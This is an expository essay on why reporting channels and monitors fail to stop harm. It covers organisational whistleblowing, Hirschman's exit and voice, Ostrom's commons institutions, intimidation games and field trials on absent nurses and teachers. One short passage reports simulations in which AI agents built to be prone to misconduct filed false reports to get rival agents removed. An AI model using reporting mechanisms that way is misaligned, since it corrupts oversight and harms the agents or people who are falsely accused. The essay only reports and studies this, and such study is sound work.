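# Why monitors fail when their complaints reach no one able to act

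## What a complaint needs in order to stop harm

People inside an organisation are often the first to see that something is going wrong, and many organisations now also run software that flags errors and misconduct. Research on whistleblowing, complaint handling and AI oversight examines whether the observer speaks up, who receives the report, and whether the recipient can act on it. An accurate report can have no effect. Suppose a technician at a bus depot finds that a batch of new brake discs is cracking, and she fills in the company's safety form correctly the same afternoon. The form goes to an inbox that a manager opens once a month. The manager has no authority to take buses off the road, and the buses run on cracked discs for weeks.

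The technician could have done more, such as telephoning the head of the depot or refusing to sign the buses out. Much of the dispute is about how much an organisation should depend on employees to go this far.

### Monitors, channels, norms and institutions

A monitor is a person or AI system in a position to notice wrongdoing or error, whether or not that is its job. The technician is a monitor, and so is a program that scans payments for fraud. A reporting channel is any route that should carry a monitor's complaint to someone else, such as a hotline, a form, an automatic alert or a conversation with a line manager.

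An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code shell or messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes only systems that work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things in the world through their tools, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, each system had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer. Such a system can do damage many steps before a person looks at its work. An agent can also serve as a monitor. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes simulations in which agents competed for rewards and could report one another for breaking the rules.

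A norm is a standard of conduct that an individual follows without compulsion, such as "do not cheat" or "report cheating". An institution is the rules that set who watches, who decides, what happens after a breach and how someone can contest a decision. Political scientists often use the word "institution" more widely. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) is a glossary for the school of research that Vincent and Elinor Ostrom founded. It quotes a definition of institutions as the prescriptions people use to organise any repeated and structured interaction. That definition also covers norms.

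Crawford and Ostrom (1995), from the same school, sorted institutional statements into shared strategies, norms and rules in *A Grammar of Institutions*. In McGinnis's summary, a shared strategy states who does what and under which conditions, as in "technicians report cracked discs when they find them". A norm adds "must", "may" or "must not", as in "technicians must report cracked discs". A rule adds an "or else" that names whoever has the job of imposing the penalty, as in "technicians must report cracked discs, or else the head of the depot suspends them". Colleagues who shun a silent technician also put pressure on her, but McGinnis does not count this as an "or else", because nobody holds the position of enforcer. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a later paper on the scheme, disputes the distinction between norms and rules, arguing that outside routine behaviour one can always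 assume an "or else" of some sort.

McGinnis also observes that the enforcer named by a rule needs a reason to act, which may be a penalty for neglecting the duty or only the enforcer's own norms and interests. A company can order its manager to open the safety inbox every morning, but somebody has to check that he does, and somebody has to care whether the checks happen. Norms therefore operate inside institutions too. McGinnis represents an internalised norm as an extra quantity, delta, which a person gains from following the norm on top of any material payoff. A large delta may lead the technician to fill in the form even when she loses something by doing so, but it doesn't affect when the manager reads it.

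### Insiders, assigned monitors and outsiders

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the definition of whistleblowing that researchers use most often. In it, current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". On this account, the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the wrongdoing and has to find someone who has it. Read strictly, the definition might not cover the technician's form, since the manager who received it could not take a bus out of service. Some earlier writers used "whistleblowing" only for disclosures outside the organisation. Near and Miceli included internal reports, partly because no research had yet shown that the two kinds differ.

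An assigned monitor's alert comes from a person or system whose job is to look for problems. Near and Miceli treat internal auditors and ombudsmen as whistleblowers whose job requires them to report wrongdoing, and warn that unofficial pressure can still push them towards silence. Their example is a US Defense Department auditor who alleged that he was transferred against his will after he reported a contractor's pricing of aircraft parts. Separating alerts from other whistleblowing is still useful in practice because an alert usually has a set format and a named recipient, so when it fails an investigator can ask what the recipient did with it. An employee with no such role has to work out whom to tell, and the obvious person, her supervisor, may be the one at fault.

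Outsiders who complain, such as customers, suppliers, competitors or passers-by, can see harm that insiders miss or prefer to ignore. But they usually know less about its cause and may not know which department could end it.

### From noticing to remedy

Five steps lie between a fault and its remedy:

1. A monitor notices the fault and recognises it as one.
2. The monitor reports it.
3. The report reaches someone with authority over the activity.
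4. That person acts while action can still prevent the harm.
5. Someone corrects what the organisation has already accepted because of the fault, such as a passed inspection, a paid invoice or a published finding.

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, the legal sociologists Felstiner, Abel and Sarat divide the early part of this sequence into three stages. In "naming", a person perceives an injury; in "blaming", the injury becomes a grievance against someone; and in "claiming", the grievance becomes a dispute. They consider each stage subjective and unstable, so the disputes that reach court are a poor guide to how many injuries people have suffered.

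Near and Miceli's model consists of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to halt the activity, and then whether to punish the whistleblower. The model goes directly from the observer's decision to report to the organisation's decision about halting, so it doesn't cover the time when the technician's form is in the monthly inbox. The technician has reported by then, but nobody entitled to decide for the company has decided anything. In the model, an observer who gets no suitable response inside the organisation may start again by going public, which is one form of escalation (passing a concern to someone with more authority). Each new round takes time, during which the harm may continue.

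Hospitals have turned the sequence into a formal procedure. In a rapid response system, ward staff who see a patient getting worse call a specialist team to the bedside. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, describes an "afferent limb" that identifies the patient and calls for help and an "efferent limb" that provides it. According to the review article *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, the afferent limb can fail when staff do not detect, record or act on the change, and a late call counts as a failure, as does a missing one. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* reports that in about 22% of team calls, staff had failed to respond when the patient met preset criteria, and it associates these failures with a higher risk of death or unplanned intensive care. Because this rate is based on calls, it probably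 misses patients for whom nobody ever called.

Nurses on a ward in a Canadian tertiary care hospital used to take their concerns to the junior doctors looking after the patient. Under a new system, described in *Impact of a Local Low-Cost Ward-Based Response System*, a nurse who saw any one of seven warning signs called the senior resident directly, who could examine the patient, start resuscitation and summon critical care. The signs included a systolic blood pressure below 100 and the less specific "serious concern". The ward introduced the list of signs and the new recipient together, so a before-and-after comparison could not easily separate their effects. Getting a complaint to someone able to act also does not guarantee better outcomes. *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system* cites observational studies and two randomised trials with conflicting results on hospital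 deaths and serious adverse events, and notes that commentators often blame poor implementation when a system shows no effect.

### Timely review, power to stop and power to reopen

Timely review means that someone reads and judges a complaint while there is still time to prevent the harm. Its strictest form is real-time monitoring, in which a person or a program follows the activity as it happens. If a tenant emails the letting agency about a bulging ceiling on Friday evening, the ceiling falls on Sunday, and the agency reads the email on Monday, the review comes too late. How quickly a complaint must be reviewed depends on the harm, so a monthly check is enough for complaints about the price of canteen lunches.

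A reviewer has to judge whether a complaint is true as well as read it. Some reports are false, meaning that they accuse someone who has done nothing wrong, whether by mistake or to gain an advantage. In the simplest mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tried, any report led at once to the removal of the agent it named. Agents that the researchers had made prone to misconduct used false reports to get rid of competitors.

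The power to stop is the authority to halt an activity or revoke the access of whoever is carrying it out. Suppose a swimmer tells the cashier at a public pool that the chlorine is burning her eyes. The cashier believes her, but only the duty manager, who is at lunch, may close the pool. Stopping an AI agent also requires a technical mechanism, such as an emergency stop, which is of little use if nobody on duty has permission to use it. Staufer and colleagues include monitoring and emergency stops among the 45 items of information they looked for on each agent.

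The power to reopen is the authority to suspend, re-examine and reverse a result that an organisation has already accepted. A well-known example of its absence comes from baseball. In June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out from a perfect game (one in which no opposing batter reaches base) when the umpire Jim Joyce wrongly called a runner safe at first base. Joyce watched the video after the game and publicly admitted the mistake. Umpires that season could consult video only on disputed home runs, and the sport's commissioner, Bud Selig, let the call stand. Many journalists thought Selig could and should have overturned it, so he may have had the power and not used it. In a poll of 100 players soon afterwards, 86% supported leaving the result alone.

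Someone has to deliberately create the power to reopen a decision. McGinnis lists the conditions that apply by default when no rule changes them, and one is that a party keeps any outcome it can physically obtain and defend. Institutions that have lasted tend to offer a way to contest decisions. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a list from research on shared resources such as fisheries, includes monitors who answer at least partly to the users, penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and rapid access to cheap local forums for resolving conflicts. Because the list comes from institutions that survived, we can't tell from it how many others had the same features and collapsed.

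### A worked example of 100 faults

Some invented numbers show how losses build up along the steps. Of 100 faults, monitors notice 80%. They report 50% of those they notice. Of the reports, 25% reach someone with authority, and that person acts in time on 50% of those. The number of faults stopped is

100 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 5.

The table compares this starting point with three improvements.

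| | Noticed | Reported | Reach someone with authority | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone who notices reports | 80 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Every report reaches someone with authority | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Both changes | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Perfect willingness to report would double the number of faults stopped, and a perfect route to authority would quadruple it. Raising a step's rate from *p* to 100% multiplies the result by 1/*p*, so the largest gain comes from the step with the lowest rate. With the last two rates at 25% and 50%, at most 12.5 faults in 100 would be stopped even if monitors noticed and reported every one.

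Which step has the lowest rate is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between organisations, so the example is not evidence that institutions are the weaker part. If monitors reported only 25% of what they noticed and 50% of reports reached someone with authority, 5 faults would still be stopped. Reporting everything they noticed would then raise that number to 20, while getting every report to someone with authority would raise it only to 10.

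The sum also treats the steps as independent, which they may not be. Suppose the person with authority has time to read only ten reports. If all 80 noticed faults now produce a report, she still reads ten and stops five. Futility, the belief that reporting will change nothing, may also keep monitors quiet. If a working channel raised the reporting rate from 50% to 75%, a perfect route to authority would stop 30 faults instead of 20. The sum also leaves out false reports, which would take up some of the reader's time, and the power to reopen. At the starting point, five of the ten reports that reach someone with authority arrive too late to prevent the harm, but some of that harm may still be reversible.

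Harm may continue because individuals are unwilling to speak, because the institution is unable to respond, or both. Willingness matters because no institution can act on a fault that nobody mentions, and because the officials who run a channel need norms of their own. The technician's case suggests that the institution's ability matters too, since she noticed the fault and reported it correctly on the day she found it. An investigator can't identify the weak point by counting reports. An organisation that receives three complaints a year may have few faults, timid staff, or staff who have watched earlier complaints disappear. To tell these apart, the investigator has to know what monitors saw and did not report, and what happened to each report they made.

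## Theories of when reporting works and when it backfires

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how declining firms, organisations and states learn of their decline and recover. He distinguished two responses by dissatisfied customers or members. Exit is leaving, as when a diner stops going to a restaurant. Voice is trying to change things, as when the diner sends the soup back. A restaurant owner who loses customers sees the takings fall but may never learn why. A diner who complains can name the fault, but this helps only if the owner listens. In these terms, reporting wrongdoing is a form of voice.

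Complaining is usually harder than leaving. In later reflections on the book, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally free, except for people who feel loyal, while voice takes time, effort and sometimes money. Easy exit can also weaken the complaints that remain. His best-known case is the Nigerian state railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, moved their goods to lorries. The railway could afford to lose them because public money covered its losses.

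A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave and the organisation would suffer. Voice therefore works best when members can leave but don't do so at once, and loyalty can keep them there long enough to complain. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models this argument as a game. Leaders can prevent members from leaving by choosing a suitable policy, and voice is the members' capacity to take part in setting that policy. Using voice is a burden to members, but it gives them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. Suppose a nurse's resignation would cost a clinic 10, and changing the rota she objects to would cost it 4. The clinic gains 6 by changing the rota to keep her, and a say in the rota lets her claim part of that gain.

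Wrongdoing often removes this surplus. A firm that profits from fraud may lose nothing when the bookkeeper who objects to it resigns, and its managers may be glad to see her go. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, points out that he assumed governments and firms would heed the people agitating for change. Employees who report misconduct can't rely on their employers to heed them.

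### What makes a report effective

Near and Miceli (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, asked which reports get wrongdoing stopped. They called empirical research on the question "woefully absent" and argued that nobody should encourage whistleblowing without knowing something about what makes it likely to succeed. They counted a report as effective if the wrongdoing ended at least partly because of it and within a reasonable time. A report of fraud doesn't qualify if the fraud stopped only because the firm went bankrupt, or if it stopped ten years after the complaint.

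Several of their factors concern the people involved. A report is more likely to work if others find the reporter credible and if she has power in the organisation, for example because it would struggle to replace her. Giving her name also helps, since an investigator can then question her and judge her motives. Anonymity protects her from reprisals but may make her report less effective. The person who receives the report also needs credibility and power. A report is less likely to work if the wrongdoer has these qualities. For example, a hospital would find it harder to suspend a surgeon who brings in a third of its income than a new porter.

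Reporting also works better when the evidence is convincing and the wrongdoing clearly breaks the law, because the recipient then has less room to call the matter a difference of opinion. An organisation resists when it depends on the wrongdoing. A factory can easily dismiss a storeman who steals tools, but it may be unable to meet its orders without the illegal overtime that a supervisor has reported.

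Near and Miceli expected reporting to work better in organisations where colleagues regard it as legitimate and the general climate discourages wrongdoing, and worse in rigid bureaucracies. An organisation with power over the outside world is also harder to change. For example, the only employer in a town can ignore a newspaper story that would ruin a small shop.

These factors help to explain the responses Near and Miceli described in their earlier article. An authority may discount an allegation as "sour grapes", which is easier if the reporter lacks credibility. It may treat the breach as a minor technicality, which is easier if the evidence is thin or the law unclear. Or it may investigate and prosecute vigorously. The 1995 model consists of propositions drawn from theory and preliminary research, so it identifies what to measure but doesn't show how much each factor matters or how the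 factors combine. For instance, it doesn't establish whether a good photograph can make up for a junior reporter's lack of standing.

### A simple model of the decision to report

A monitor deciding whether to speak can weigh four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the report leads to action, *b* the value she places on that action, *w* the worth she places on reporting for its own sake, and *c* the cost of reporting, including any retaliation she expects. She reports if

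*p* × *b* + *w* > *c*.

Rearranging shows that she reports only if *p*, the chance of success, exceeds (*c* − *w*) / *b*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, a monitor with *w* = 0 reports only if *p* exceeds 0.2. If *p* is 0.1, the expected value of action is 1, which is less than *c*. She will still report if following the norm is worth more than 1 to her, but nine in ten such reports change nothing. Once *w* exceeds 2, she reports even when she is certain that nobody will respond.

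*w* resembles the delta in the Ostrom school's account of norms, and may include more than a sense of duty. Hirschman came to think that he had underrated voice in some situations, including those where its cost "turns into a benefit". People can value taking part in a protest or a campaign, so the hours they spend on it are partly a reward. An employee who reports a dangerous machine might feel the same, though filling in forms is more solitary than marching.

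Research on employees treats the other terms separately. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) proposed that fear of retaliation and perceived futility both help explain how social influences at work, such as a supervisor's ethical leadership, affect internal reporting. Fear raises *c*, and futility is a low *p*. A policy that protects reporters from dismissal may therefore do nothing for a monitor who expects her manager to throw the report away. According to a digest in The Psychologist, Miceli, Near and two co-authors similarly suggested in 2012 that organisations, which often concentrate on protecting whistleblowers afterwards, could also teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence and strengthen their sense that they have some leverage.

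Suppose 100 monitors each notice one fault. All have a *b* of 10 and a *c* of 2, but their values of *w* are spread evenly between 0 and 2. At *p* = 0.1, the 50 with *w* above 1 report, and 5 reports lead to action. An ethics campaign that raised everyone's *w* above 1 would produce 100 reports and 10 actions. Doubling *p* to 0.2 instead would also get practically everyone to report, because even a slight attachment to reporting would then be enough, and 20 reports would lead to action. Improving the channel increases both the number of reports and the share that lead to action.

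That advantage depends on the assumed spread of *w*. If all 100 monitors valued reporting at more than 2, they would all report at either rate, and doubling *p* would only double the number of actions. The model can therefore show when norms and channels reinforce each other, but the strength of the norms in a particular workplace has to be measured.

### How failed reports silence other monitors

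Monitors rarely know *p*, so they estimate it from what they have seen happen to earlier reports. They decide whether to speak based on that estimate, but whether speaking helps depends on the true value. An employee who underestimates *p* stays silent even though the channel works. One who overestimates it bears the burden of reporting for less benefit than she expected.

New warehouse employees might start out as if they had already watched ten reports, three of which led to action. Their estimate of *p* is then 3/10, and it falls to 3/(10 + *n*) after they watch *n* further reports fail. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2 as before, employees with *w* = 0 stop reporting after five failures, when the estimate reaches 3/15, or 0.2. Those with *w* = 0.5 stop after ten failures, at 0.15, and those with *w* = 1 stop after twenty, at 0.1.

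Once employees stop reporting, they generate no new cases that could correct their low estimate, even if the warehouse appoints a new safety manager who acts on six reports in ten. Only employees with a strong norm still report, and their successes can bring others back. After five failures, one visible success raises the estimate to 4/16, or 0.25, which is enough for employees with *w* = 0 to start again. After twenty failures, one success raises it only to 4/31, about 0.13. Employees with *w* = 1 return, but those less attached to reporting need to see more successes.

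If the manager repairs a faulty forklift and tells nobody, colleagues of the person who reported it may count the report as a failure. The company may have good reasons for secrecy, such as the privacy of the person accused, but secrecy makes employees less likely to report later problems. Retaliation affects the other side of the inequality. Colleagues who see a reporter moved to night shifts may raise their estimate of *c* from 2 to 4, and those with *w* = 0 would then need a *p* above 0.4 to report.

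### Why acting on every report can backfire

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (later published as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*), found a reason to be cautious about a channel that responds to every complaint, which the argument so far favours. In their game, a principal can intervene, an agent (a person or an official, not an AI) may misbehave, and a monitor can send the principal a message. The principal can't verify the message, and the agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

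Take a hospital where a purchasing manager may be accepting kickbacks from suppliers, a clerk sees the invoices, and a finance director decides whether to investigate. The trouble develops as follows:

1. The director promises to investigate whenever the clerk complains, and only then. She also promises to keep complaints secret.
2. The manager warns the clerk that he will make her suffer if anyone investigates him.
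3. An investigation would now prove that the clerk had complained, so the promise of secrecy is worthless.
4. The clerk stays silent, and the manager never has to carry out his threat. Intimidation costs him nothing.
5. The director receives no complaints and sees no sign of kickbacks.

In their 2013 draft, Chassang and Padró i Miquel called this outcome "silent corruption". They propose garbling the monitor's information, which means weakening the link between complaints and interventions. The director sometimes investigates when nobody has complained and sometimes doesn't act on a complaint, so an investigation no longer reveals that the clerk complained. To maintain his threat, the manager has to punish her after every investigation, even when she hasn't complained, and he may lose a trained assistant and attract attention by doing so.

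In an example with invented numbers, a corrupt manager loses 10 if he is investigated and another 6 if he then punishes the clerk. The clerk stays silent if he threatens her and complains if he doesn't. If he threatens her, his expected loss is 16 times the chance that he is investigated when she stays silent. If he doesn't, it is 10 times the chance that he is investigated when she complains.

| Chance of investigation after silence | Chance of investigation after a complaint | Manager's loss if he threatens | Manager's loss if he does not | Does the threat pay? |
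|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 6 | Yes |
| 20% | 30% | 3.2 | 3 | No |
| 40% | 60% | 6.4 | 6 | No |
| 60% | 90% | 9.6 | 9 | No |

In the last three rows, a complaint multiplies the chance of an investigation by the same 1.5, so the manager learns equally little from an investigation about who complained. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's recommended rule of thumb of first getting monitors to complain, then scaling up enforcement without changing how much interventions reveal. If the kickbacks are worth 5 to the manager, he keeps taking them when his expected loss is 3 but has reason to stop when it rises to 6. The director does best to start with the 20% and 30% rates, learn what the clerk knows, and then move down the table.

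Garbling means that the director investigates some honest managers and ignores some true complaints, and ignored complaints persuade other monitors that reporting is futile. The decision model also needs correcting so that *p* measures how much a report raises the chance of an investigation. If the director at first investigates 20% of the time without a complaint and 30% of the time with one, *p* is only 0.1, and a clerk with *b* = 10, *c* = 2 and no attachment to reporting stays silent even without a threat. Once the rates reach 60% and 90%, *p* is 0.3 and she speaks. The director may therefore depend on clerks with strong norms at the start and need them less later.

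The case for garbling is weaker when someone can check the complaint directly. An engineer can look at a cracked brake disc, and taking a bus off the road for an hour need not accuse anyone. Ignoring some of these complaints at random would be reckless. Routinely inspecting buses that nobody has complained about is a much better way to hide who reported, because it makes action more likely when nobody complains without making it less likely when someone does.

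### False reports and heavy penalties

Automatic action also makes false reports more useful to the people who file them. Suppose 5 of 100 managers take kickbacks, and clerks report 4 of them. If 4% of the 95 honest managers are also falsely reported, the director receives 4 true reports and about 4 false ones. If she then starts suspending every accused manager immediately, and rivals who want a manager's job double the number of false reports, about two-thirds of the reports will be false. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations produced this kind of abuse among AI agents. Chassang and Padró i Miquel allow for monitors with different motives to misreport, and show that a principal can still use unverifiable reports to place limits on how much corruption there is.

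Requiring several people to report the same person can fail as a safeguard when the penalty is severe, as Pei and Strulovici (2019) showed in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*. Their model has one potential abuser and several potential victims. If the penalty for conviction far outweighs what the abuser gains from a crime, abusing one person makes him less willing to abuse another, since a second victim adds to the risk. A person he has abused therefore has reason to think that he has left the others alone and that they won't support her accusation. But she gains more from reporting when others report too, because a lone accusation is less likely to succeed.

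People then decide whether to report based partly on what they expect others to do, and less on what happened to them. Pei and Strulovici found that this can make the reports almost uninformative and crime highly likely. One of their remedies is to reduce the punishment. A severe penalty deters little if the reports no longer help distinguish guilty people from innocent ones.

Results of this kind show that a trade-off exists and when it appears, but not how large it is. Whether intimidation silences one clerk in twenty or half of them depends on how much retaliation hurts, how often people lie and what a wrongdoer stands to lose. Researchers have to measure these in experiments or real organisations.

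### Monitoring by the people who share a resource

In the hospital example, the clerk sees the fraud, the director can act on it, and the manager can punish the clerk. Elinor Ostrom studied communities in which the same people often noticed breaches, suffered from them and made the rules. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared groups that shared irrigation water, pastures, forests and fisheries. Some had kept their arrangements working for centuries, and Ostrom drew the eight design principles mentioned earlier from them. Four of those principles directly concern reporting.

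Monitoring can take almost no effort when users do it themselves. In some irrigation systems, farmers take turns with the water. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the water a little longer, but the next farmer is waiting at the gate. The waiting farmer notices immediately if the first one runs over, has a direct interest in stopping him, and does not need a hotline to report it.

Under graduated sanctions, a farmer who takes water out of turn during a drought may pay a minor fine the first time and face exclusion only after repeated breaches. Ostrom thought many users follow a rule as long as they believe most others do too. A small fine reminds the offender that people are watching and reassures everyone else that breaches are noticed. Light first penalties also limit the damage from a false report, and users may be more willing to report a neighbour when they know he won't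 lose his livelihood over one mistake.

Farmers in Valencia have long taken disputes over irrigation to a water court that meets weekly outside the cathedral. An accused farmer can answer the charge within days, while people still remember who opened which gate. Farmers also help change the rules, so they can fix one that keeps causing disputes, and they may be more willing to follow rules they helped change.

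The remaining principles deal with clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suit local conditions, freedom from outside authorities who would override the group, and layers of organisation for larger systems. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner later examined mutual enforcement in laboratory experiments. Hurwicz (2007) noted in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* that they disagreed with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought enforcement required an external sovereign.

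Unlike members of an irrigation community, employees of a large company may not know one another, can leave within weeks, and seldom write the rules they work under. Faults often harm customers who never see the workshop. Ostrom's principles suggest moving the power to check and object closer to those who bear the harm. But evidence from the long-lived groups she studied doesn't show how well the same features would work among 50,000 employees in twenty countries.

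### Who guards the guardians?

A report can fail because the person who receives it is lazy, frightened or corrupt. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Hurwicz took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard to watch him, the chain has no end.

Hurwicz distinguished the game that lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which includes illegal moves as well as legal ones. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive. A company's reporting policy describes only the legal moves, in which an employee files a complaint, a compliance officer reads it and the board decides. In the true game, the officer can also lose the complaint, warn the person it names or mark it as resolved. Hurwicz added that nobody can carry out a rule without money, information and legal authority. He also accepted that a normally law-abiding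 person may see no advantage in obeying the rules when everyone else breaks them.

He saw several ways out of the endless chain of guards. Some enforcement needs no guard, as in a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Voters can act as the highest guards, because they have a reason to remove a corrupt official and the power to do it. Employees who file complaints rarely have the power to remove the manager who reads them.

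Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz said this works only if being watched makes the guards behave honestly. It fails if all three agree to divide the treasure. Hurwicz also described a real agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. A clerk there who complained to her supervisor would have been reporting the bribery to someone who shared the money. Higher judicial officials eventually ended the scheme with a sting operation. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so self-interest was enough to make them expose the bribery rather than tolerate it.

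Hurwicz also relied on people he called "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to influence other guards. In the decision model, a strong norm in one clerk produces only that clerk's reports, while a strong norm in the director who reads them can raise *p* for every clerk in the building. If *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, clerks with *b* = 10 and *c* = 2 will report without any norm of their own. Hurwicz thought intervenors may be rare, so a company that needs one in every post is likely to have some posts without one.

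## Experiments with human monitors

Researchers have tested parts of these theories by changing who watches, or what happens after a bad record, in some places but not others. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which places get the change, so any later difference between the groups comes from either the change or chance. Most of the trials are about modest problems such as absent nurses and missing gravel, which are easier to measure than bribery or abuse. In some, researchers also tracked what happened after an accurate record reached the person who should act on it.

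### Who decides what follows from a record

Government nurses in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, in India, staff small health posts that should open six days a week. Researchers who visited weekly for over a year in 2002 and 2003 found the posts closed 56% of the time, and in only 12% of those cases was the nurse on duty somewhere nearby. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, describe what happened when Seva Mandir, a local charity, began to record attendance and the district administration promised to punish the worst absentees. The scheme had four steps:

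1. The nurse stamped a register at her post three times a day, using a locked machine that printed the date and time.
2. If official work such as a meeting or a vaccination round took her elsewhere, she wrote this in the register and claimed an "exempt day", which counted as a day worked.
3. Each month the charity counted her absences and sent the record to the health centre that supervised her, with a summary for the district's chief medical officer.
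4. The health centre checked the exempt days and made any deduction from her pay.

A nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence. If she did so in a second month, the government would suspend her.

The lottery covered two groups of posts, those with one nurse and those with two. In the first group, the charity monitored 33 posts on Mondays and left 39 unmonitored as a comparison. In the second, it monitored 16 posts, checking on the nurse with a yearly contract three days a week, and left 12 unmonitored. Researchers then made unannounced visits to both groups.

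From May to October 2006, monitored nurses who worked alone were present on 59% of Mondays, compared with 30% in the comparison group. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were present on about 25% of Mondays and the comparison group on about 35%. At posts with two nurses, the gain in attendance lasted longer but had also disappeared by the summer of 2007.

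As the nurses' actual attendance fell, recorded exempt days and "machine problems" increased, but recorded absences did not. Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine didn't have to stamp, and she could get a replacement only by meeting the charity's staff at her post, so she could avoid being monitored by staying away.

Nurses could not invent exempt days for long without help from the health centre, which knew what work it had assigned. The number of official meetings had not increased, but nurses were reporting more "surveys" and "immunization work" in the villages, where nobody could check. When the researchers asked for a list of approved days, the officials refused to share it. The chief medical officer received graphs showing the rise in exempt days, yet hardly any nurses lost pay in the later months.

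Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials never wanted the scheme. The head of the district had proposed it, so they could hardly refuse, but they were the ones who had to face the nurses' complaints. In Hurwicz's terms, granting exemptions was an attractive illegal move that looked like a legal one, because it kept the rules in force on paper and gave the district head no grounds for disciplining anyone.

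The size of the early gain is uncertain because visits to the comparison posts began only in September 2006, and the estimate for nurses who worked alone, about 28 percentage points, has a standard error of about 15. The account of the decline is more certain because the registers show which excuses replaced attendance. Few patients came even during the good months. Visitors found fewer than one patient on average at an open post, so the public put little pressure on officials to keep the scheme going.

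Seva Mandir had already tried a similar idea on its own staff. It ran village schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports a trial in 113 of these schools that began in September 2003. In 57 of them, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

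Those teachers' monthly pay followed a formula. For *d* days of attendance, a teacher received

500 + 50 × max(0, *d* − 10) rupees.

A teacher who came to school on 15 days earned 750 rupees, and one who came on 24 earned 1,200. In the 56 comparison schools, every teacher earned 1,000 rupees and was reminded that the charity could dismiss teachers for poor attendance, though it dismissed nobody during the trial.

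Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% for teachers without them. Children in the camera schools received about 30% more days of teaching, and after a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. The gain in attendance was smaller but still present in 2006 and 2007, when the researchers returned for another year of visits and found attendance of 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the rest.

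No group of teachers had cameras without the new pay, so the trial could not directly separate the effect of being watched from the effect of money. Duflo and colleagues instead compared attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. Near the end of a month, a teacher who had missed most of it could no longer pass ten days, so coming to work earned him nothing extra, although the camera would still record his absence. When the count restarted on the first of the next month, attendance among these teachers jumped, while teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. The researchers' statistical model also suggests that money alone could explain the gap between the two groups of schools. Both results depend on the assumption that a teacher's fear of a scolding doesn't start afresh each month, which is plausible because the charity judged its teachers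 over a year or more.

| | Nurses | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Government | Charity |
| Record | Time stamps | Dated photographs |
| What set the penalty | Supervisors, who could excuse absences | A pay formula |
| If the equipment failed | Monitoring stopped until the nurse got a new machine | The teacher rang a hotline, and the charity replaced the camera |
| Present during the first phase | 59%, against 30% | 79%, against 58% |
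| Present later | 43%, against 43% | 72%, against 61% |

*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre behind both trials, concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. Comparing the two trials supports only a narrower claim, because discretion was not randomly assigned to supervisors and the programmes differed in other ways. The teachers were on short contracts with a charity that wanted its scheme to succeed, while many of the nurses had permanent government posts. A government that disliked the formula could have stopped applying it, and a determined health centre could have rejected doubtful exemptions.

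Some discretion is useful. Several teachers complained of losing a day's credit after staying for 4 hours and 55 minutes, and a nurse who is out vaccinating children should not lose pay. The health centre's power to excuse her becomes a problem when nobody outside the centre can see or reverse its decisions. From September 2007, the charity required nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days, which closed one loophole but did not change the exemptions.

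### Auditors, villagers and patients

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) used the same lottery design in Indonesia to compare monitoring by a higher authority with monitoring by the people who would use the roads being built. It studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with government money, typically about $8,800 each. A local team bought the sand, rock and gravel and hired the workers. Its members could steal by claiming for materials that never arrived, or by billing for the wages of neighbours who had worked for nothing.

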